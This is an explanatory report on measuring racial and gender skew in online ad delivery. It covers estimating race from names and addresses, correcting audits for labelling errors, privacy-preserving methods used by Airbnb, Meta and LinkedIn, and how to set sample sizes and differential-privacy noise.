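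| | True gap | With a 50% threshold | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours have equal approval rates | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Group B does better than its neighbours | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Group B does worse than its neighbours | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Weighting gives the wrong gap only when the groups' outcomes differ among people with the same name and address (here, just the same neighbourhood). It underestimates the gap if the disadvantaged group does worse than its neighbours and overestimates it if the group does better. A threshold has the same problem and also mixes the effects of race with those of place, so the direction of its error is harder to predict.

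Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had stated their race. The public files contain no surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. Thresholds overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weights understated them, because in most places white applicants were approved more often than their Black and Hispanic neighbours.

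Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, and also increased the overstatement. The bias was smaller at 50% because two errors partly cancelled out. They may not do so in other data, so 50% is not necessarily the right choice. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who more often live in mixed areas, thresholds sometimes overstated the gap with white applicants and sometimes understated it.

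In other data, the bias has no consistent direction. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* finds that BISG shrinks the estimated racial gaps in the outcomes it examines. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) finds that in health records, estimates from names and addresses often overstated how common a condition was among minorities. A platform that can see who received each ad should therefore prefer weights to thresholds, since it only has to judge how members of a group fare compared with their neighbours.

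A newer correction, BIRDiE, compares people with different surnames in the same area to separate race from place. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains that this method assumes a surname is related to the outcome only through race, location and other recorded facts. That assumption might fail for ads, for instance if the platform responds to a user's language and Hispanic users with Spanish surnames are more likely to speak Spanish than other Hispanic users. In the comparison with language models, BIRDiE overcorrected.

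### Correcting a paired-ads test

Weighting and BIRDiE both require the auditor to match each person's probability with that person's outcome. An outside auditor has the name, address and estimated race of everyone on the list uploaded to Meta, but Meta's report gives only totals, so the auditor cannot tell which people saw the ad. The regional method also requires a single label for each person, because each person must go on one list or the other.

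Earlier corrections were also designed to measure a gap for a single system, whereas a paired-ads test compares two ads. Imana and colleagues therefore developed a correction that needs only totals:

1. Apply BISG to voters whose race is known, and measure how many of the people labelled Black or white belong to another group.
2. Build an audience with equal numbers of people labelled Black and white, run the two ads, and read the number of viewers with each label from the platform's report.
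3. Use the error rates to work out what delivery to Black users and to everyone else would produce these numbers.
4. Estimate how many Black and white people saw each ad, and enter these estimates in the usual Z-test.

They illustrate the problem with an audience of 30,000, half labelled Black and half white. At North Carolina's error rates, the 15,000 people labelled Black include only 7,466 who are Black, and the 15,000 labelled white include about 2,155 who are Black. The first ad reaches 976 people labelled Black and 1,065 labelled white. If x is the fraction of Black users reached and y the fraction of everyone else, then

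7,466x + 7,534y = 976

2,155x + 12,845y = 1,065

Solving the two equations shows that the ad reached about 5.7% of Black users and 7.3% of the others. Imana and colleagues express this as an average delivery rate of 6.5% and a skew parameter, S, of 0.87, where 1 means no skew. Black users' chance of seeing the ad was 0.87 times the average, and everyone else's was 1.13 times.

The second ad in the example has no skew. If the auditor had built the lists from everyone's true race, the Black shares of the two audiences would have differed by 7 percentage points, with a Z of 4.07, above the test's significance threshold of 1.64. With BISG labels, the gap shrinks to 2 points and Z to 1.39, so the audit misses the skew. After the correction, the gap is about 6 points and Z is 3.73, the same as if the auditor had built the lists with BISG but then learned each viewer's true race.

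To see how often this happens, the researchers simulated ads with different amounts of skew, because real ads would have cost too much and their true skew would have been unknown. They kept the average delivery rate at 6.5%, so each ad reached about 650 people in an audience of 10,000 and about 2,000 in an audience of 30,000. The table shows the values of S at which a test with true race detects skew but an uncorrected test with BISG labels does not.

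| Audience for each ad | 50% threshold | 70% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.73 to 0.91 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| 30,000 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| 120,000 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.97 |

With the smallest audience and lowest threshold, an ad that reached 4.7% of Black users and 8.3% of everyone else could pass the uncorrected test. Larger audiences and higher thresholds narrow the range of skew the test misses.

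In the simulations, the corrected test detected the skew throughout these ranges, but its Z statistics probably overstate the certainty. In the worked example, the correction enlarges the measured gap about two and a half times. It enlarges any chance difference between the ads by the same factor, but the test uses the margin of error that would apply if the auditor had counted the viewers' true races. If the margin also increased by that factor, Z would stay close to 1.39.

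Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they correct only for the expected error and ignore the uncertainty around it. Their method is therefore more useful for estimating the size of a skew than for proving that it exists, which still requires more viewers or better labels.

The method also assumes that the platform's skew follows people's true race. Under this assumption, Imana and colleagues prove that labelling errors can hide skew but never create or exaggerate it. They defend the assumption by noting that Meta's delivery software uses rich behavioural data, which probably reflects race more closely than BISG does. But if the software partly favoured wealthy neighbourhoods, the labels would be related to delivery in the way Chen and colleagues describe, and the correction could enlarge a measured gap that was already too big.

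BISG would let auditors work in states whose voter files omit race, but they have to measure its error rates on people whose race is known. North Carolina's rates may not apply in Oregon, where far fewer people are Black. An auditor could try error rates from several states and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Estimating a group's share without trusting individual labels

A platform auditing itself can apply BISG to the people who saw an ad and to those who did not. It needs only each racial group's share of these two sets, and it can estimate those shares well even if many individual labels are wrong. Statisticians call this kind of estimation quantification. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) applied it to fairness audits.

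The simplest version counts the labels and then adjusts the count:

True share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the fraction of Black users that the software labels as Black, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of other users that it labels as Black. The platform estimates both from a small sample of people whose race it knows, such as those who answered a voluntary survey.

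This could recover the gap that disappeared in the earlier survey example. An ad reached 2,000 of 10,000 Black users and 3,000 of 10,000 white users, but Black users who had seen it were more likely to answer the survey than Black users who had not. Suppose BISG labels 70% of the Black users and 10% of the white users as Black. Among the 5,000 viewers, it labels 1,400 + 300 people Black, or 34%. The adjusted share is (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.40, or 2,000 people, which is correct. Among the 15,000 users who did not see the ad, it labels 42% Black, and the adjusted share is 53.3%, or 8,000 people. The estimated reach is therefore 20% for Black users and 30% for white users, which matches the true 10-point gap.

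The platform used the survey only to find out how often the labels were wrong, so the different response rates were not a problem. The method would fail if the Black users who answered had less typical names or addresses than those who didn't answer, because the survey's error rates would be wrong for users who didn't answer.

Fabris and colleagues compared several such methods in over 700,000 estimates on three data sets: American incomes by sex, criminal defendants by race, and Taiwanese credit-card customers by sex. They made the make-up of the groups differ between the labelled sample and the data under test, as might happen when a survey attracts an unusual set of people. Their preferred method, SLD, starts with each person's estimated probability of belonging to a group and the group shares in the labelled sample. It then revises the probabilities to fit the new data, recalculates the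 shares from them, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

| Average error in the measured gap | Incomes, by sex | Defendants, by race |
|---|---|---|
| Counting labels | 38 points | 54 points |
| Weighting by probability | 30 points | 34 points |
| SLD | 5.5 points | 17 points |

These results come from tests that changed the make-up of the data being examined, sometimes drastically. When the researchers varied only the size of the labelled sample, weighting worked better than SLD, with an average error on the income data of about 1 point, compared with 2.5. The simple adjustment was unreliable with small labelled samples because the platform could not estimate its error rates well. An error of 17 points would be far too large for most ad audits. None of the tests used ads or BISG, so a platform should first try the method on members whose race it knows.

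### Objections to guessing people's race

People who decline to state their race may not want a company to infer it from their name, but a company can use BISG without asking them. The estimate is probably special category data under EU law, even when it is wrong. Imana and colleagues used public American voter files and did not seek consent because they had no way to contact the voters.

Many of the estimates are wrong. Fabris and colleagues acknowledge that such methods exploit links between a group and a trait, and so may reinforce stereotypes. They add that people can be harmed when someone else assigns them to a group, even if the assignment is accurate.

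Elliott and colleagues designed BISG to measure differences between populations. It was later used to identify individual borrowers who might be owed money under settlements with car lenders. Those borrowers stood to gain, but a company could use the same calculation to decide whom to avoid.

An audit needs only group totals, which can be useful even when the labels inferred for individuals are poor. In tests by Fabris and colleagues, one method estimated groups' shares accurately although its labels for individuals were sometimes worse than random guesses. Anyone who stole those labels would learn little about a particular person. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race misstated the size of racial gaps but could still help show their direction.

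This reply addresses the complaint about wrong labels better than the complaint about consent. The software still calculates a probability for each person before adding up the results, and SLD slightly improved the individual labels as well as the totals. Making BISG more accurate would reduce the number of people it mislabels, but it would also reveal more about people who chose not to state their race.

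## Keeping group labels separate from advertising data during the audit

Whether group labels come from a survey or from BISG, an audit of ad delivery has to match each person's label with the ads that person saw. The simplest way is to put both in one file, but then anyone who opens the file can read the race of every user in it. Some techniques make such a file less revealing, and others produce the group totals without creating one. The right technique depends on who might misuse the data.

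| Who | What they already hold | What a joined file would tell them |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | Users' accounts and the ads each user saw | Each user's race |
| The label holder, such as a survey company | Each person's race | Which ads each person saw |
| The auditor | Often nothing about individuals | Both |
| An intruder | Nothing | Both |

A platform that estimates race with BISG is its own label holder, so it can only separate the data between teams.

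### Coarsened records at Airbnb

Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes. This protects people from a casual reader, but not from someone who has the key to the codes or can recognise a person from the rest of the record. Few users see exactly the same hundred ads, so a list of the ads a person has seen can identify them almost as well as a name.

Airbnb, the home-rental company, faced this problem in Project Lighthouse, which it began in 2020 to find out whether hosts turned away Black guests more often than white ones. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) explain the design in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*. They mainly wanted to stop anyone from learning the race of guests in bulk, because someone interested in only a few guests could look at their profile photos.

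The method makes records less precise until the file is k-anonymous, meaning that every row matches at least k − 1 others in every column except the sensitive one, here race. The example uses k = 2 and five guests who have had booking requests accepted and rejected.

| Guest | Accepted | Rejected | After coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
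| 3 | 2 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | Removed |

An employee who looks up guest 1 in Airbnb's ordinary records now finds two matching rows. But if both rows are labelled "white", the employee still learns guest 1's race. Airbnb therefore also requires each set of matching rows to contain at least p different races, and changes a label at random where necessary. It chose k = 5 and p = 2.

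An outside research partner supplies the labels:

1. Airbnb coarsens the booking records and gives each row a random code. It does not keep the link between codes and accounts.
2. It encrypts the guests' first names and photos, with the same codes, so that only the partner can open them.
3. The partner's staff record the race they perceive from each name and photo, and send back the codes and races.
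4. Airbnb joins the races to the coarsened records, applies the rule on p and removes the codes. It deletes the stored data after 30 days.

Airbnb wanted perceived race because hosts react to what they see. Its preliminary research had also found BISG too inaccurate for this purpose.

The partner sees guests' faces and races but not their bookings, while Airbnb's team sees bookings and races but not names. Basu and colleagues list the attacks that are still possible. An employee of the partner could match the photos to public ones, which they consider likely but only moderately harmful. A member of Airbnb's team could alter the software to keep the link between codes and accounts, which they consider unlikely but which would expose every guest in the file.

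Project Lighthouse found a gap in booking success, which Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) defines as the rate at which guests have a reservation confirmed after clicking "Reserve". Tobin's *Airbnb anti-discrimination study finds bias persists in bookings* reports that in 2021 the rate was 91.4% for guests perceived to be Black and 94.1% for those perceived to be white, in a random sample of 750,000 requests.

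Coarsening makes such gaps harder to measure. Basu and colleagues simulated experiments intended to narrow the gap, and found that coarsening raised the smallest change they could reliably detect by up to 20%. It also biased the estimates. With 400,000 requests and a true improvement of 1 percentage point, the average estimate was 3.4% too low at k = 5 and 11.3% too low at k = 100. Larger samples made the estimates more precise but did little to remove this bias.

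Airbnb later developed a way to check, without looking at race, whether coarsened data are still good enough. In *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse*, Bloomston, Burke and colleagues (2025) score how closely each coarsened column follows the original and set minimum scores. They tested these minimums on about 400,000 coarsened versions of synthetic census data that included race. Data that met the minimums led to the same statistical conclusion as the originals in 95.7% of tests, compared with 74.3% for data that did not.

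Airbnb then looks for the smallest sample that passes. If an analysis would need n people without coarsening, the company tries samples between n and 2n. In one real analysis, it chose 200,000 people. Data minimisation tends to be a matter of judgement, but this search gives it a specific sample size.

Coarsening the data would do little harm to an audit of a single ad, because each record only needs to show whether the person saw the ad. A file covering hundreds of ads would need so much coarsening that it might no longer show which people saw which ads.

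### Adding up labels that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation avoids creating a file that combines group labels with advertising data. In the simplest version, software splits each label into two random-looking numbers, called shares, and gives each share to a different organisation.

Suppose five people say whether they belong to a group, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For each person, the software picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends it to party A. It subtracts that number from the label, adds 100 if the result is negative, and sends the answer to party B.

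| | Label | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Ben | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Cleo | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Dan | 1 | 64 | 37 |
| Eva | 0 | 91 | 9 |
| Total, last two digits only | 3 | 79 | 24 |

Each party adds up its own column and keeps the last two digits. The two totals sum to 103 (79 + 24), which ends in 03, so three people belong to the group. B cannot tell from its number for Ana, 64, whether she is one of them. She is if A's number for her is 37 but not if it is 36, and B has no reason to think either more likely.

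To count how many group members saw an ad, the parties add only the viewers' shares. If Ana, Ben and Dan saw it, A gets 83 and B gets 19. The sum is 102, so two of the three viewers belong to the group. The group makes up 60% of the eligible audience and 67% of the actual audience. If each person counts once, the delivery variance is about 0.07.

This tells A and B who saw the ad, which the platform may not want to reveal. It can hide the viewers with homomorphic encryption, which lets people do arithmetic on numbers they cannot read. The platform encrypts a 1 for each viewer and a 0 for everyone else. A multiplies each person's encrypted number by its share for that person and adds up the results, and B does the same. Non-viewers contribute nothing, although neither party can tell who they are. A and B combine their encrypted totals, and the platform decrypts the answer, 2. (The encryption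 must wrap around at the same number as the shares, here 100.)

The platform learns one total. A and B learn nothing about any individual unless they compare shares, so an intruder would have to break into both to learn about anyone. In the EU, the AI Act's ban on access by other parties may still forbid sending the shares.

### Meta's encrypted survey

Meta adapted this method for its survey asking Instagram users their race. *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021) presented the privacy methods the company was then developing and piloting. *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (Austin, 2021) described the survey method as "still under development". The design was complete by the time the survey began in July 2022, and Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy*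 (2022) describes it.

Each person who clicked the invitation received a random number. YouGov, which ran the survey, stored the answers under these numbers and did not know whose they were. Meta kept the list that matched numbers to accounts but could not see the answers. YouGov split each answer into shares, sent the shares to outside institutions including three American universities, and had to delete the original answers within 30 days.

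To test a product, Meta encrypts a measurement for each respondent, such as a score from its ranking software, and names the group it wants to examine. The share-holders add up the scores for that group, add noise and return the encrypted sum, a single number that Meta then decrypts.

Everyone holding a share of an answer would have to cooperate to recover it, and even then the answer would be linked only to a random number. The protection is weaker against YouGov and Meta working together. Until YouGov deletes the original answers, the two companies could match them to accounts without anyone else's help.

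Meta designed the survey to study products such as Instagram's ranking of posts, and said it could not and would not use individual answers in its ads system. It does not appear to have published any results. Multi-party computation does work on advertising data. In July 2021, Meta began testing Private Lift, an ad-measurement product that uses it, with advertisers.

### LinkedIn's two teams

LinkedIn's system keeps race estimates and product data with separate teams inside the company. Badrinarayanan and colleagues published the design in 2024, but their demonstration left out the homomorphic encryption. Osoba and colleagues describe the full version, which LinkedIn now uses. It works as follows:

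1. The testing team uses BISG to estimate the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial groups. It adds the answers from the voluntary Self-ID survey after changing about 5% of them at random. It also blurs any probability above 0.825, because a value close to 1 could reveal that a member had answered the survey.
2. Each team scrambles its member IDs with a secret key, and the other team scrambles them again. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a member ends up with the same code in both files. The testing team joins the files by these codes and then deletes the codes.
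3. The product team has encrypted its own column, which records how the software treated each member. The testing team multiplies these values by the race probabilities and adds them up without being able to read them.
4. The product team decrypts the results, which contain only group averages.

If LinkedIn applied this to an ad, the average for a group would be the ad's reach in that group, weighted by probability as before. This is the sum of the probabilities for members who saw the ad, divided by the sum for all members. LinkedIn's encryption allows addition but not division, so the testing team multiplies both sums by the same random number and sends them separately to the product team. If the sums are 120 and 600 and the random number is 7, the product team receives 840 and 4,200. It divides the first by the second to get 20%, without learning either original sum.

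Osoba and colleagues checked the encrypted calculation on synthetic data with known answers and found it accurate to within 0.0003. They then tested two real systems, neither of which delivers ads. The first ranks members. They compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, as one group, with everyone else and found no significant sign that it ranked either group unfairly in the top six places. The second recommends items to members, and the quality of its recommendations did not differ significantly among the six racial groups.

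These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the groups is significant. The intervals also don't account for errors in BISG. In the test of recommendations, every group scored below 80% of the average for the full data set, so the members tested were probably unusual. Osoba and colleagues suspect this happened because they had to exclude some states with strict privacy laws.

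The system protects members from a curious employee on either team and from an intruder who copies one team's files, but not from LinkedIn as a whole, which has the names, locations and product data and could combine them. In Meta's survey, by contrast, organisations that Meta did not control held the answers.

### What the encryption costs

The arithmetic is practical as long as the audit needs only sums and counts. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, from Divvi Up, a service that collects statistics in this way, calls general-purpose computation "far too expensive" for the amount of data a real application produces. Sums, counts and histograms are fast to compute, and a phone can split a measurement into shares in under a millisecond.

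*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) tested secret sharing on six months of records from a large European jobs site. The calculation covered about 1.78 million applications from 688,000 people and took about 46 minutes. Under the planned design, an independent body would ask applicants for their group after the hiring decision and create a dummy share for anyone who declined, so the employer could not tell who had answered. In the trial, the company acted as the independent body and used only ages and genders that applicants had already given it. The trial therefore shows that the method is fast enough, but not that applicants would trust it or that the two organisations could work together.

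Staff time is a bigger expense. The jobs site needed a data scientist for about five months, mostly to connect its databases and build a dashboard. At LinkedIn, testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system run by a single team, because many faults appeared only when the two sides exchanged data.

The audit takes even longer if the auditor wants to test the platform's predictions as well as count who saw an ad. *PrivFair* (2022) lets an auditor run test cases through a company's model without seeing the model or showing the company the cases. The model must make every prediction under encryption, which is much slower. The result would also leave out rival advertisers' bids.

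### Sealed hardware and users' own devices

A secure hardware enclave can do complicated calculations much faster. The enclave is a protected area of a computer's processor that keeps its data encrypted in memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The processor signs a statement identifying the program running in the enclave. The platform and the label holder check this statement before sending their encrypted files. The program joins the files inside the enclave, releases the group totals and erases everything else.

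An enclave is meant to hide the data from the platform, the label holder and any intruder who controls the rest of the machine. But everyone has to trust the company that made the processor, and researchers have broken into enclaves several times. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted the keys that Intel's enclaves used to sign their statements, so an attacker could have forged a statement. Physical access makes some attacks easier, which is a reason not to run an audit in the platform's data centre.

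Another approach leaves the data on users' phones. Analysts send a question to many devices and receive one combined report, as *Differentially Private Federated Statistics* explains. That paper is from Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that includes Apple. Apple used the approach to look for bias in a feature that lets people add an official identity document to an iPhone, according to the same group's *Eyes Off My Data*. Apple added noise, asked users to opt in and limited storage to 90 days.

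For an ad audit, a phone could store its owner's stated race and a list of the ads it had displayed. It could split its answer to each audit question between two servers run by different organisations. Phones did something similar for Covid exposure alerts, which Divvi Up's *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* describes as probably one of the largest uses of multi-party computation so far.

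Storing people's race on their own devices would leave no central file for an intruder to steal. However, the platform's app must not be able to read that data, and people who opt in may see different ads from those who do not. Experts consulted by Partnership on AI also warned that collecting data privately does not by itself prevent other harms, such as putting people in the wrong category.

### Collusion and false inputs

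Secret sharing fails if the parties holding the shares collude. If A and B compared their columns, they could work out all five labels, and the published total would not reveal that they had. He and colleagues assume this will not happen because an employer and an outside body have different interests. Using more parties makes collusion harder if all of them are needed to recover a label. Otherwise, users depend on contracts and access rules.

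Encryption also makes false data difficult to notice. If Eva's phone submitted 50 instead of 0, the group total would be 53 out of five people. In a survey of millions, such an error might go unnoticed because each share looks random. The blog Educated Guesswork discusses this problem. One solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden number is within the permitted range without revealing it. *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) describes a system that builds such proofs into the shares. Oasis Labs, which helped build Meta's survey system, says in *Privacy-Preserving AI* that it used them too.

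A proof of this kind would reject an entry of 50, but it would accept a false 0 or 1. A platform that wanted to pass an audit could leave some male viewers of a job ad out of its encrypted list, and nobody else could see the omission. *P2NIA* (2025) proposes a simpler exchange, in which the platform gives the auditor a single artificial data set, with enough noise to protect real users, and the auditor measures fairness on that. The auditor still has to trust that the platform started with accurate records. Auditors could partly check those records by recruiting volunteers to record the ads they see and comparing the results with what the platform entered for them.

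### Exact totals can still reveal individuals

Even if everyone follows the rules, the totals can reveal someone's label. An analyst can subtract one total from another to learn a single person's group, even when the labels are encrypted. If all three viewers in the earlier example had belonged to the group, one count would have revealed all three labels.

LinkedIn's design has a related weakness, because a product team could enter 1 for one member and 0 for everyone else, and the group averages would then give a good indication of that member's estimated race. The random changes to the Self-ID survey answers would not protect a member who never took the survey. LinkedIn requires approval for each new measurement and sets minimum group sizes, partly to prevent attacks that compare results.

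A minimum group size prevents the release of a count as small as three viewers, but an attacker can still subtract one large total from another to learn a single person's group. Airbnb's design assumes that an attacker will obtain the data from only one analysis, which becomes less realistic the more often a company runs an audit. Meta's survey design adds noise to every total, so a difference of one between two totals no longer shows which group the person missing from one of them belongs to.

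## Setting the sample size and the privacy noise

Adding random noise to the totals protects individuals but makes the audit less accurate. The auditor can recover the lost accuracy by including more people, but that puts more people's data at risk. To minimise data, the auditor decides how small a gap between groups is worth detecting, then calculates the least data needed to detect it.

Somebody has to decide how small a gap is worth acting on, because this cannot be determined statistically. If a job ad has 3,000 viewers, a 5-point shortfall in the share of women means that 150 fewer women see the ad. The examples below use a 5-point gap.

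### How many people a percentage needs

The simplest task is to estimate one group's share of the eligible audience from a random sample of n people. If the true share is p, then in 95% of samples the estimate will fall within this distance of it:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so an auditor who doesn't know p should assume that value. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2, which rounds up to 385 people.

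Guidehouse, the consultancy that checks Meta's figures under its settlement, gives the same number in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) and adds that 385 people are enough for a population of 500 million. Accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Meta aims for 6,000 users per sample, nearly sixteen times as many, which reduces the margin to about 1.3 points, about a quarter of what it is with 385.

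These figures apply to a share of the whole sample. To estimate what percentage of Black users saw an ad, the auditor needs 385 Black users in the sample. If they make up a tenth of the audience, a random sample would need about 3,850 people.

Delivery variance also gives more weight to people who see more ads, which makes the estimate less precise. If a fifth of the people in a sample of 6,000 receive four-fifths of the impressions, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,850 equally weighted people. The margin of error is then 2.3 percentage points instead of 1.3.

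### How many viewers a paired-ads test needs

Comparing two ads takes more people than measuring one, because chance affects both percentages. The auditor also has to choose a significance level and a power. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a gap when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real gap of the chosen size, so a test with 80% power misses such a gap one time in five.

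Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula. For two ads with equal numbers of viewers, it becomes

Viewers per ad = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, 0.84 to the power, and p₁ and p₂ are the group's shares of the two audiences. If women make up 50% of one audience and 55% of the other, each ad needs about 1,560 viewers. Auditors who look for skew in only one direction, as Imana and colleagues do, can replace 1.96 with 1.64 and manage with about 1,230.

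Singh and colleagues leave errors in group labels to later work, but these errors can increase the sample size an audit needs. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so if wrong labels shrink the gap to 70% of its true size, as in the earlier example of dilution, the auditor needs about twice as many viewers. The table also shows how many people the ads must target if each reaches 6.5% of its audience, the rate Imana and colleagues used in their simulations.

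| Labels | Measured gap | Viewers per ad | Target audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 5 points | 1,560 | 24,000 |
| Shrink the gap to 70% | 3.5 points | 3,200 | 49,000 |
| Shrink the gap to 35%, roughly as BISG does in North Carolina | 1.75 points | 12,800 | 197,000 |

Data minimisation does not always favour the less precise label. An auditor could ask a few thousand people for their race, or estimate race from the names and addresses of nearly 200,000 people. Asking collects more sensitive information about each person, but estimating involves far more people, none of whom agreed to take part.

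The formula also gives the smallest gap that a given sample size can reliably detect. With 650 viewers per ad and perfect labels, that gap is 7.8 points at 80% power, so a 5-point gap may easily exist even if the test finds no significant difference.

Singh and colleagues let the auditor set a tolerated gap above zero. To show that a true gap of 5 points exceeds a tolerance of 2, the auditor must detect a difference of only 3 points, which takes about 4,300 viewers per ad. Singh and colleagues also suggest that a company auditing itself might reverse the test and assume the system is unfair until the data show otherwise. The company could then not pass just because its test was too small to detect unfairness.

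### Small and overlapping groups

A platform that compares an ad's reach in two groups can choose how many people to sample from each. Singh and colleagues show that the best split depends on how much the outcome varies within each group, not on the groups' sizes. If an ad reaches 5% of one group and 20% of the other, about 35% of the sample should come from the first group. When the outcome varies equally in both, the sample should be split evenly.

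If a minority makes up 10% of users, a simple random sample needs about 2.8 times as many people as a sample split equally between the minority and everyone else, for the same precision. But the equal split includes 1.8 times as many members of the minority, and the platform has to label people by group before it can choose them. The equal split may therefore intrude more on the group that the audit is meant to protect, even though it samples fewer people overall.

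Some groups are too small to test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a few people may not provide conclusive evidence, however large the disparity looks. If an ad reaches 6.5% of users overall, chance alone would often leave out every member of a small group. Even if no one in the group saw the ad, the result is significant at the 5% level only when the group has at least 45 members.

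Combining attributes quickly produces small groups. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of software that predicts medical risks, calculated that it needed roughly 8,000 patients per group to detect a 5-point gap. It needed more than an ad test would because part of its measure counted only patients who had the predicted outcome. None of its 78 groups was large enough; the median had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. The study recommends calculating the smallest detectable gap for each comparison instead of quoting one figure for the whole audit.

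Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, twenty tests of a perfectly fair system will produce one false alarm on average. A simple remedy is to run each test at the 0.25% level (5% divided by twenty), but each comparison then needs about 1.9 times as many people.

Merging groups reduces the sample an audit needs. Osoba and colleagues merged six racial groups into two for LinkedIn's ranking test because the test compared people in neighbouring positions, and six groups would have required enough examples of fifteen pairings. But if an ad over-serves Hispanic users and under-serves Black users, merging those groups can cancel out the two gaps. An auditor can instead keep the groups separate and pool many similar ads, which reveals a general pattern but not which ad caused it.

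### What differential privacy promises

Once the auditor knows how many people to include, the next question is how much noise to add to the totals. Differential privacy provides a rule. It compares two versions of a data set that differ in only one person's data, and requires every possible published result to be almost as likely under one version as under the other:

P(result from one version) ≤ e^ε × P(same result from the other version)

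The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect people better. An attacker might know everything except which of the two versions is real, and start out thinking both equally likely.

| ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Attacker's greatest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4.5 | 90 | 99% |

The Laplace mechanism is the usual way to make a count satisfy the rule. The auditor finds the count's sensitivity, which is the most that one person could change it, and divides this by ε to get the scale of the noise. The software then adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The noisy count's distribution therefore peaks at the true count. One person's data can move that peak by at most the sensitivity, which changes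 the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

For example, a platform might count how many of an ad's impressions went to each group, counting at most 5 per person. If ε is 1, the noise scale is 5 and the standard deviation is √2 × 5, or about 7 impressions per group. That is 2.4 percentage points for an ad with 300 impressions, but only 0.07 points for one with 10,000. Noise matters mainly for ads with few impressions, because its effect shrinks in proportion to the number of impressions, while chance variation in who sees the ad shrinks only with the square root of that number.

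Under the limit of 5, the platform must ignore any impressions a person receives after the fifth. If men typically see the ad three times and women eight times, the platform counts only five of the eight, so the audit understates the difference.

The platform must also decide what to protect. The noise in this example hides whether a person is in the data. If an attacker already knows that someone saw the ad and wants to learn their race, the noise protects less well. Changing that person's race in the data moves up to 5 impressions from one group to another, which changes two counts, so the protection against this attacker is only ε = 2. To restore ε = 1, the platform must double the noise.

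### How noise biases the result

The noise averages zero, but it can still inflate delivery variance, which is calculated from absolute gaps. Suppose an ad's 300 impressions were split equally between men and women, exactly matching the eligible audience. Noise in either direction would create an apparent gap, so with the noise from the previous example, the measured delivery variance would average about 0.0125 instead of 0.

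The effect shrinks as the true gap grows. If the true delivery variance is 0.10, noise raises the measured value about as often as it lowers it, and the errors nearly cancel. Guidehouse reports that Meta describes the same pattern in its own figures.

Chance also raises the measure, even without added noise. If a coin toss decided whether each impression of an ad went to a man or a woman, the delivery variance would average 0.023 over 300 impressions. That variance correctly describes who saw the ad, but it does not mean that the software favoured anybody. Although wrong labels usually lower the measure, there is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out.

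Noise can also turn a small count negative. If the platform then replaces negative counts with zero, small counts become too high on average, and a badly under-served group looks better served than it was. With a noise scale of 5, a true count of 2 becomes 3.7 on average. For a group that makes up 10% of the eligible audience and received 2 of an ad's 100 impressions, the average measured shortfall drops from 8 percentage points to about 6.4.

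Pooling makes this worse. If a group received no impressions from any of 100 ads, the adjusted counts would still add up to about 250. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) note in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* that some analysts release out-of-range results unchanged, which keeps both the privacy protection and the accuracy guarantee. A platform could keep the negative counts in its calculations and hide them only in a public chart.

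### Why repeated measurement costs privacy

Each new release reveals a little more about the same people. In the worst case the values of ε add up, and their total is called the privacy budget. A platform that publishes counts for the same users every week at ε = 1 reaches a total of 52 after a year. To keep the yearly total at 1, it would have to make the noise in each week's counts 52 times larger, with a standard deviation of about 370 impressions per group.

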